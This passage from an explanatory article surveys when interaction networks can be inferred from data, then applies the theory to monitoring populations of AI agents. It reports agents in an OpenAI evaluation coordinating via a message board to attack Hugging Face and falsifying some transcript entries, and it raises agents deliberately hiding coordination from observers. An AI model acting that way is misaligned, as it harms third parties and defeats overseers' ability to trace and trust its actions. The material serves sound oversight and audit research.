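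Trajectories also help when actions are numbers instead of yes-or-no choices. *Learning Gaussian Graphical Models from a Glauber Trajectory Without Mixing* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies Gaussian variables, each with at most d neighbours. Let α be the smallest correlation between two neighbours once all other variables are fixed. About d log n/α² snapshots contain enough information to find the graph, but the known algorithm that works with this many takes time n^Ω(d). It is not known whether a polynomial-time algorithm could work with as few snapshots.

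Shen and colleagues find the graph from a trajectory in polynomial time, after about d³ log n/α⁵ updates per variable. Ignoring constants, the formulas for 10,000 variables with d = 5 and α = 0.2 give about 1,150 snapshots, or 3.6 million updates per variable for a trajectory. The trajectory can end before the process settles down, which could take arbitrarily long. But Shen and colleagues warn that the constants make their algorithm impractical, and their experiments support this.

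### Links between observed agents when others are hidden

If some agents are hidden, a trajectory can contain information that no number of snapshots can provide. Suppose the observer sees agents 1 and 2 from the parity example but not agent 3. These two agents are exactly independent in snapshots, so unlimited snapshots and computing time would not reveal that they interact.

The trajectory does reveal the link between agents 1 and 2. Agent 3 rarely updates during a short period, so agent 1's preference still reverses when agent 2 changes. The observer does not need to know agent 3's state, or even that agent 3 exists, because Z depends only on the choices of the two agents being compared. Gaitonde and colleagues show that the same algorithm recovers all the direct links between observed agents, no matter which other agents are hidden.

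This does not solve the problem of restricted Boltzmann machines, where observed agents are linked only to hidden ones. The algorithm correctly returns an empty graph, but the observer cannot learn from it which agents respond to the same hidden neighbour.

### More than one network

More data can also help an observer of links. Chin and colleagues and others gave evidence for hardness below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, dλ² = 1, when the observer has a single network. Suppose the observer instead has T networks of the same agents, with the same communities but newly drawn links in each. Combining the links multiplies the average degree by T and leaves λ unchanged, so fast recovery becomes possible when T·dλ² exceeds 1. In the earlier example of a million agents in 100 communities, dλ² was 0.94, so two networks are enough.

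Ghasemian, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Detectability thresholds and optimal algorithms for community structure in dynamic networks*, analysed a long sequence of networks in which agents can change communities. Between one network and the next, each agent keeps its community with probability η and otherwise picks one at random. Belief propagation can use this by passing messages between an agent's earlier and later selves as well as along the links within each network. The messages are informative when

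dλ² > (1 − η²)/(1 + η²).

| Probability η of keeping the community | Threshold for dλ² |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0 |

For the 100 communities, η only has to exceed about 0.18. When η is 1, any difference between the link probabilities is eventually enough. In experiments with 512 agents, two communities and 40 networks, both belief propagation and a faster spectral method worked nearly down to the threshold.

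With two communities, a single network below the Kesten–Stigum threshold does not contain enough information for weak recovery, so the additional networks supply the missing information. With five or more communities, one network may contain enough information, and the additional networks let a fast algorithm use it. Ghasemian and colleagues conjecture that for two communities no algorithm succeeds below their threshold either. The formula assumes that links are independent from one network to the next, given the communities. If agents contact the same people every day, this assumption fails and a second day's record adds little information.

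Two networks may share some links because both are incomplete copies of one original. Suppose each link in the original appears in each copy independently with probability s. If the observer can match the agents by name, combining the copies raises the average degree from d to (2−s)d, and the threshold for dλ² falls from 1 to 1/(2−s). When s = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.67.

Without names, the observer must first find out whether the two networks are related. For networks without communities, the threshold for doing this with known fast methods is s = √α ≈ 0.58, where α ≈ 0.338 is Otter's constant, a number from the counting of trees. *Detecting Correlation Efficiently in Stochastic Block Models* (2025) proves that sufficiently strong communities lower this threshold. It does not show that a second, unmatched network helps to find weak communities.

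### A few known members

Knowing a few members of a planted clique can make the rest easy to find. The seed method described earlier would take millions of years to find a clique of 60 in a million vertices, and almost all of that time would go to wrong guesses at eight members. If eight members are already known, the guessing is unnecessary, and message passing should find the other 52 almost immediately. If 20 are known, message passing is unnecessary too, because on average only about one vertex outside the clique is linked to all 20.

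Known labels help less in a sparse block model, because each label is informative mainly about nearby agents. If the observer knows the communities of a fraction f of all agents, there are about f·dᵗ known labels at distance t from a given agent, and their squared signal-to-noise ratio is about f·(dλ²)ᵗ. Below the Kesten–Stigum threshold, this ratio shrinks with distance, so the benefit is roughly proportional to f. Above the threshold, the ratio grows with distance, and distant labels become useful.

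Any fixed fraction of known labels therefore allows weak recovery, however weak the communities are. In the example with 100 communities and 15 contacts per agent, suppose the observer knows 10% of the labels. If a remaining agent has contacts with known labels, the observer can copy one of those labels. This gives the right community for about 20% of agents, compared with 1% for random guessing.

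That is still far from what the data may allow. In Ghandali's simulations with five communities, belief propagation had an accurate solution just below the threshold but reached it only when started from the true labels. Knowing enough of the labels should therefore lead it to that solution. The simulations do not show how many are enough, because they started with either all the labels or none.

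### Cascades and interventions

A cascade is the spread of something, such as a rumour or a product, from one agent to others along links. If the observer knows when each agent adopted, the second agent to adopt must be a neighbour of the first, so each cascade reveals a link. A network of 1,000 agents with three neighbours each has 1,500 links. If each cascade starts at a random agent and is equally likely to spread first along any of that agent's links, it takes about 12,000 cascades on average to reveal every link. For n agents with d neighbours each, this method needs on the order of nd·log(nd) cascades and hardly any computation. Using the later adoptions as well would reduce the number of cascades needed.

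Without timestamps, the observer sees only which agents eventually adopted, and two adopters may be many links apart. Timestamps can mislead if agents hear the news from an outside source, because the first two adopters may then be unconnected.

Experimenters who can control the agents do not have to wait for informative events. Suppose they can set every agent's state, let each agent make one new choice in response, and then reset them all. If they repeat this with one agent's initial state reversed, only that agent's neighbours change their choice probabilities.

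For a parity of ten agents among 1,000, reversing one member changes the others' probability of buying from 0.9 to 0.1, or from 0.1 to 0.9. If each setting is repeated 100 times, this difference of 0.8 is more than ten times the noise. The experimenters need one initial setting and 1,000 variations of it, which takes about 100,000 rounds. Finding the ten members then takes about a million comparisons, whereas exhaustive search through snapshots would take 8 million years.

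A weaker intervention may reveal much less. If the experimenters force one member of the parity to buy and wait for the others to settle, every other agent still buys half the time. The product of the remaining nine is now biased, so the problem is a parity of nine instead of ten. The intervention is most useful if the experimenters hold the other agents fixed or observe the responses before those agents change.

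### Records that fit several graphs

Data collected over time do not always determine the interactions. Angulo, Moreno and colleagues (2015) showed in *Fundamental limitations of network reconstruction* that two different interaction matrices can produce exactly the same trajectory in systems that follow differential equations, such as populations of species that eat or help one another.

For example, suppose the abundance x₁ of one species changes at the rate

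x₁ · (1 + a₁₁x₁ + a₁₂x₂),

where a₁₂ is the effect of a second species. The observer sees both abundances stay at 1 forever. The rate must therefore be zero, which means that a₁₁ + a₁₂ = −1. This equation holds if a₁₂ is 0, 1 or −0.5, so the second species may have no effect, help the first, or harm it. Watching for longer gives the same equation again.

This is a limit of information, not computation, because every solution predicts the record equally well. A computer with unlimited time could list all the solutions but would have no basis for choosing one. A planted clique of 60 vertices in a graph of a million is different, because the graph almost certainly contains only one clique of that size and the difficulty is finding it.

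An intervention can supply the missing equation. If the observer doubles x₂ to 2 and the first species begins to grow at a rate of 0.5, then a₁₁ + 2a₁₂ = −0.5. The two equations together give a₁₂ = 0.5, so the second species helps the first. In general, the data must vary enough to provide as many independent equations as there are unknowns, a condition called persistent excitation.

Angulo and colleagues proved that, apart from exceptional cases, finding out which links exist requires persistent excitation (sufficiently varied data), just as finding out their strengths does. Prior knowledge, such as limits on the possible strengths, can relax this requirement. If all the observer knows about the form of the interactions is that they are pairwise, sufficiently varied data can still show which species affect which, but not how strongly.

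In Glauber dynamics, random updates keep disturbing the system, so unlike the two species, it never comes to rest. But noise also limits inference when the record is short. *On the reconstruction limits of complex networks* (Murphy, Lizotte and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a single possible link that has a prior probability of 1/2. In each of 20 noisy measurements, the link appears with probability 0.4 if it exists and 0.2 if it does not. Eight appearances raise the probability that it exists to 0.89, and four lower it to 0.14. If the link were equally likely to appear whether or not it existed, the probability would stay at 1/2 after any number of measurements.

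The same limit applies to whole graphs, since no reconstruction can contain more information about the true graph than the data do. In simulations of Glauber dynamics with 100 agents, 250 links and 500 time steps, Murphy and colleagues found that even a method based on the true model made mistakes and did no better than guessing when interactions were very weak. They also propose an index that measures how much the graphs consistent with the data differ from one another. If the assumed model is right, large differences indicate that the record is inadequate, even when the true graph is unknown.

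## Could observers of AI agents face such a barrier?

No published study appears to have applied these thresholds to populations of AI agents, meaning programs in which a language model decides what to write or which tool to use. The claim that an observer of such agents could have enough data to map their interactions, but no fast way to do it, is therefore an inference from the general theory. It needs five premises:

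- The observer has no direct record of who influences whom.
- The signal lies between the information threshold and the computational threshold.
- The random models behind the thresholds describe the population well enough.
- The observer has no timed record of individual choices and cannot intervene.
- The population is large enough for the gap to matter.

Whether these premises hold depends partly on who is observing. A company that runs all the agents may have every message and be able to rerun the agents, while a member of the public may see only some of their posts.

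### Seeing a message and being influenced by it

Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, provides a public record of this kind. Agents post, comment and vote, and humans are meant only to watch. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers the forum's first three and a half days, when 6,159 agents were active. Its network has 70,145 links, each from one agent to another that it replied to. *Emergence of fragility in LLM-based social networks* (AIhub, 2026), an interview about another Moltbook study, describes a similar network in which agents are connected by their interactions through posts and comments.

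Building such a network takes little computation, but its links are replies, which need not show influence. Holtz found that 93.5% of comments received no reply and that 34.1% of messages were exact copies of others. An agent that pastes the same advertisement under hundreds of posts acquires hundreds of links, even though none of those posts changed what it wrote. An agent may also act on a post without replying to it, which leaves no link in the network.

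The network also depends on the definition of a link. Holtz found that about 20% of links had a matching link in the other direction. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026), which covered the first 12 days and counted only comments made directly on posts, found about 1%.

*Social Networks of LLM Agents* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two graphs that such records tend to merge. The exposure graph has a link from one agent to another if the second has seen a message from the first. The influence graph has a link only if the first affected the second. In their model, an agent can respond only to what it has seen, so every link in the influence graph is also in the exposure graph.

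Their formula for influence starts with a score for each source, which is the reader's exposure to that source multiplied by the source's standing in the network. If s_j is the score of source j, its share of the influence on the reader is

s_j^(1/β) / Σ s_k^(1/β),

where β measures how widely the reader spreads its attention. Take three sources with scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. When β is 1, these are also their shares of influence. When β is 0.3, the first source has 81% of the influence, and when β is 3 it has only 39%. An observer who knows the exposure graph but not β therefore cannot tell whether one source dominates. Liu and colleagues assume this formula and do not measure each link separately, so real influence may follow a different rule.

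An experiment can measure changes of opinion that agents do not express. In *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* (2026), one or two agents tried to persuade the others in networks of 18 to 42 agents. Across 4,400 runs, the researchers logged every message each agent saw. After each round, they asked the agents a fixed multiple-choice question about the topic and calculated their opinions from the probabilities the model assigned to each answer. When two persuaders competed, seeing a persuader's message reliably predicted a change of opinion in the next round, and messages passed on by other agents had a smaller effect. The agents rarely mentioned these changes in their posts, so an observer who saw only the posts would have missed most of them. The researchers treat the effects as associations because they did not randomise which messages each agent saw.

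The premise that influence is not directly recorded therefore usually holds, but a complete log of which messages each agent has seen greatly narrows the search. Among Holtz's 6,159 agents, there are about 6 × 10¹³ sets of four others that might jointly influence a given agent. If that agent has seen messages from only 12 others, there are 495 such sets.

### How strong is the signal?

Language models can influence one another strongly. *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in pairs on 238,682 short texts. Two models first classified a text independently, for example as sarcastic or literal. If they disagreed, one of them saw the other's answer and explanation and then decided again. The study scored influence from 0 (no effect) to 1 (the largest possible shift towards the other model's answer). The score exceeded 0.5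 in most pairings.

Agents may affect each other less in a large group, where each one reads many messages, but the effects would not have to be strong for a fast algorithm to find them. If two of 1,000 agents had a correlation of 0.2, their link would stand out after about 940 comparable snapshots.

Some models did the opposite of what their peer suggested. Depending on the task, an average of 7% to 15% of exchanges made a model more confident in its original answer, and in some pairings the figure exceeded 40%. This matters when some agents are hidden, because Bresler, Koehler and Moitra's fast algorithm for that case requires every interaction to make agents more alike.

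Conformity can involve many agents at once, but unlike a parity, it leaves correlations between pairs of agents. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 agents that exchanged meaningless labels until they agreed on one. Each agent remembered the last 20 labels it had heard, and the more capable models tended to amplify whichever label was most common in their memory. An agent that always followed the majority of 21 independent others would have a correlation of 0.18 with each of them. In a system of 1,000 agents, an observer could find these correlations from about 1,200 snapshots, even though the interaction involves 22 agents.

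None of these experiments tested for interactions that are invisible in pairs, so the results do not rule out such interactions. A parity needs an exact balance that seems unlikely to arise by accident, but agents trying to hide their coordination might create one deliberately.

Lack of data is often a more immediate problem than lack of computing time. Price and colleagues recorded 212,450 posts and comments from 15,083 accounts, or about 14 per account, and the median account was active for only 2.5 minutes. The table gives the minimum number of joint observations needed to identify whom an agent responds to. It assumes that 90% of the time the agent follows one other agent or completes a parity with four others.

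| | Any of the 15,082 other accounts | Only 12 accounts whose messages it has seen |
|---|---|---|
| Follows one other agent | 27 | 7 |
| Completes a parity with four others | 96 | 17 |

From 14 observations, an observer could identify at most one influence, and only with an exposure log. Most Moltbook accounts are therefore probably below the information threshold for this task, and more computing time would not help.

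Communities of accounts that reply to one another may be above both thresholds. A standard algorithm found 14 communities in Holtz's network, with a modularity of 0.303. Modularity is the share of links inside communities minus the share expected by chance. In a symmetric block model with 14 communities, this value corresponds to λ ≈ 0.33. The average agent was linked to about 21 others, so dλ² is about 2.3, which is above the Kesten–Stigum threshold of 1. This estimate is rough, because the real communities differ in size and such algorithms find some modularity even in networks without communities.

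### Populations that do not behave like coin tosses

Price and colleagues also built a network in which two accounts are linked if both posted in the same section of the forum. It has about 32 million links among 10,191 accounts, or 62% of all pairs. This is close to the density of the coin-toss network in the planted clique problem, but the links arise differently. All accounts that post in a section are linked to each other, so each section forms a clique. A single clique of 8,000 accounts would contain 32 million links, and one general section produces most of the links in this network.

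A clique of 60 in a coin-toss network of a million vertices is almost certainly planted. But on Moltbook, any 60 accounts that post in the general section form a clique, so finding one there is not evidence of coordination.

The semirandom version of planted clique makes this problem precise. The links between clique members and outsiders are still coin tosses, but an adversary chooses all the links among outsiders. The adversary can give outsiders more links than clique members have, so picking the vertices with the most links no longer works. It can also create other cliques of the same size as decoys. At best, an observer can then produce a short list of candidates, or find the right clique if one of its members is already known.

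When the clique has fewer than about √n members, even knowing one member is not enough to identify it, because the adversary can place that member in several cliques. If each clique has k members, each additional clique adds about k/2 links to a vertex that belongs to it. A vertex's number of links already varies by about √n/2 by chance, so the extra links do not reveal which cliques are decoys.

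The information threshold therefore rises from about 2 log₂ n to about √n. *Algorithms approaching the threshold for semi-random planted clique* gives polynomial-time algorithms for cliques of n^(1/2+ε) members, for any fixed ε > 0. The gap between the information and computational thresholds almost disappears, but because the data are less informative. For example, a clique of 60 in a million vertices is possible but hard to find in the random model, and impossible to identify in the semirandom one.

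Groups can also be easier to find in real data than in the random model. When Price and colleagues removed every section with more than 100 members, the remaining 804 accounts separated into 99 communities with a modularity of 0.90. Among the 100 best-connected accounts in the full network, an ordinary community-detection algorithm found 14 that formed a near-clique. All 14 promoted the same cryptocurrency, and some had names such as XNO_Advocate_Bot. Copied messages are another clue, and a program can find every set of identical messages in one pass through the data. In Holtz's dataset, seven templates accounted for 16.1% of all messages.

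Agents that run on the same language model may behave alike without influencing one another. In the persuasion experiment, when two persuaders argued for opposite sides, the average opinion ended close to the one the same model gave with no network. An observer unaware of this shared tendency could mistake it for influence. Mathematically, the shared model acts like a hidden agent linked to all the others, but the fast algorithms for pairwise interactions assume that the observer sees every agent and that the total influence on each one is limited. Recording which model each agent uses and testing that model on its own would remove much of this difficulty.

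### Timed records and repeated runs

Moltbook's posts and comments have public timestamps, so an outside observer can see part of a trajectory. But the fast algorithm for trajectories assumes that agents have no memory, and most language-model agents remember earlier messages. In the label experiment, each new label replaced one of the 20 in an agent's memory, which might change the agent's preference by about 0.05. The trajectory test relies on the square of this change, which is 0.0025, compared with an average of 0.115 in the parity example. The test would therefore need about 2,000 times as many observations as in the parity example. An observer who knows what is in each agent's memory can avoid this problem by comparing choices made with different memories.

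Anyone who can rerun the agents has a more direct method. *CAIR* (Giloni, Picardi and colleagues, 2025) ranks the agents in a workflow by their influence on its final output. It replaces one agent's output with a very different but still valid one, runs the rest of the workflow, and measures how much the final output changes. In tests on 30 small workflows, CAIR agreed with a statistical model fitted to many recorded runs on the most influential agent in 76% of cases. Two measures based only on an agent's position in the network agreed with the statistical model in 43% and 49% of cases.

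Position was a better guide in simple chains of agents, where one of these measures matched the reference ranking in 48% of cases, compared with 35% for the method based on repeated runs. The reference ranking is itself an estimate, so these figures measure agreement between methods, not accuracy.

Minegishi and colleagues intervened in another way, by mixing models of different sizes and filling each agent's memory with a label that identified its model. The label the population eventually adopted showed which model had the most influence. In all seven model families they tested, the most capable model's label won most often. With two labels, the larger Claude model's label won 81% of the time. This design measures the influence of a type of model but does not show which individual agents persuaded which others.

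Changing one agent at a time can miss joint effects. Suppose that any one of three agents would have caused some harm. Removing one of them changes nothing, because the other two remain. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, propose a measure for such cases. They compare the effect of removing all the agents together with the sum of the effects of removing each one alone:

ρ = (effect of removing all − sum of individual effects) / effect of removing all.

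In this example, each individual effect is 0 and the joint effect is 1, so ρ is 1. The measure shows that the agents were interchangeable, but it does not identify which three were responsible.

With 1,200 agents, testing every set of three would take 287 million runs. A procedure that needs far fewer runs starts by removing all the agents, which prevents the harm. It then restores them one at a time, and removes an agent again if restoring it brings the harm back. After 1,200 runs, the agents still missing form a set whose removal prevents the harm and in which every member is necessary. This works if the runs are repeatable and removing more agents never makes the harm return. Under these conditions, the search takes one run per agent, even though it looks exponential in the size of the group.

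An observer who sees only public messages cannot rerun the agents. An investigator who can rerun them may have to repeat every test many times, because language models' outputs are usually partly random. The outside services that the agents used may also have changed, so a new run may not reproduce the original conditions.

### How large are the populations?

Most experiments have involved too few agents for a computational barrier to matter. USC Viterbi's *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (2026) describes a simulated social network of 50 agents, 10 of which had instructions to promote a fictitious candidate. There are about 10 billion ways to choose 10 agents from 50, so a computer that checked a billion sets per second would finish in about 10 seconds. The researchers later expanded the simulation to 500 agents.

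Listing every clique in a coin-toss network is feasible with 1,200 vertices but not with a million. Price and colleagues' data included 15,083 active accounts. A coin-toss network with that many vertices would have about 2 × 10²² cliques, and a program that listed 100 million a second would need about six million years to list them all.

However, the Moltbook reply network is far sparser. Only 0.35% of pairs in Holtz's data had exchanged a reply in either direction. A random network of the same size and density would contain about 1,600 triangles and probably no group of four in which every pair was linked, so even a planted clique of five would stand out. A program could find it almost immediately by listing the triangles and extending them. In sparse networks, the barrier applies to finding groups whose members are linked to each other somewhat more often than to outsiders, as in the stochastic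 block model.

By early February 2026, Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million registered agents, about a hundred times as many as Price and colleagues saw posting or commenting. Inactive accounts do not make the inference problem harder, because an observer can leave them out. Humans may have run some of the active accounts, because checks on who ran them were weak.

### Reconstructing the actions of 1,200 agents

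In July 2026, OpenAI ran a security evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately. Some communicated through a shared message board and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI for a total of six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what happened.

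The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files from the main board and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They traced messages to the agents that wrote and read them, and found that about 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They also identified an agent that sent about 10% of all work assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it, directly or through other agents.

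The investigators made this reconstruction from an exposure record, so they did not have to infer which agents had been in contact from the agents' behaviour. They therefore avoided the problem for which the theory predicts a barrier. The group was also very large. Even in a coin-toss network of 1,200 vertices, a clique of 700 would be obvious from how many links each member had.

The amount of material was still a serious problem, as many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. METR had to rely on AI systems for most of the analysis, at a cost of about $400,000, and found them unreliable. One overlooked a large part of the data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

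Judging which events mattered and checking the AI systems' conclusions was much harder than processing the transcripts. If each of the 1,300 transcripts had five million tokens, reading them all once at the highest rate OpenAI allowed, 400 million tokens per minute, would have taken about 16 minutes.

Some of the data were missing or altered. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board, and some agents had also communicated elsewhere. The transcripts did not give the times of individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed those times and checked their method against 20 exact times. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, all apparently in small tests.

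The records also left some questions about causes unanswered. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. When nearly all agents read the same board and make the same choice, the data vary too little to show which message persuaded which agent. Many agents stopped at the same moment on July 12, for reasons METR could not determine. This could have had an outside cause, though an observer who saw only the agents' behaviour might have interpreted it as coordination.

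The agents' written reasoning offers some evidence about their motives, but Sardianos and colleagues warn against treating such explanations as proof, because a model's account of its reasoning may not match what determined its behaviour. Rerunning the agents without certain messages would have been a better test, but OpenAI had deactivated the main model involved, and neither METR nor OpenAI's own researchers could use it.

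The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months. A computational barrier in the technical sense is only one possible cause of such delays.

| Obstacle | Would unlimited computing time remove it? | What else would help? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational barrier | Yes | Timed records, known members or interventions | A clique of 60 in a coin-toss network of a million |
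| Missing data | No | Recording the missing items | Moltbook publishes vote totals but not who voted |
| Volume | Mostly, if the analysis is reliable | Better tools and more investigators | METR's transcripts |
| Unclear causation | No | Interventions or more varied behaviour | Agents that all joined the attack after reading the same board |

Nobody in the METR case tried to recover the influence graph from behaviour alone, so the case does not test whether the thresholds apply to agents. It does show that an investigation can be slow and incomplete without facing a computational barrier.

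### Incomplete and divided records

Ordinary logs often omit the links an investigator needs. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe a case in which agent A gives a task to agent B, which uses a third-party tool to call an outside service. The log contains B's call but not A's request, so the investigator cannot trace the action back to A. They prove that if a question depends on a detail missing from every relevant entry, no number of entries is enough to answer it.

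Better records need not slow agents down much. Nian and colleagues found in tests that checking each action before it happened and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds. They could also recover some information about responsibility when ordinary logs were missing. But such a record protects only what someone chose to log, and it does not show whether a message changed an agent's behaviour.

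Agents from several companies may also work together, and then no company has the whole record. Sardianos and colleagues regard this as a central problem for investigations. It is also the most plausible way a computational barrier could arise, because some agents are hidden from each company, and hidden agents can make pairwise interactions look like joint ones.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and ten of them deal with the same outside agent. If other hidden agents cancelled the correlations among fewer than ten, the company's data could show only a parity involving all ten, and there are too many possible groups of ten to search exhaustively. Timed records of the company's own agents would not solve the problem, because the ten do not respond directly to one another. Rerunning them might not help either, unless the company could also run the outside agent. This example requires finely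 balanced interactions, which nobody has shown to occur among AI agents.

The company could avoid the search if it had a record of outside contacts. Sardianos and colleagues propose that independent software record every message between agents, along with model calls, tool use, changes to memory and delegated tasks. Each entry would have a number so that missing entries would be noticeable, and investigators could compare records from different companies. They have not tested this design in operation. In the example, the company would need only the names of the outside agent's contacts, so message contents could remain confidential.
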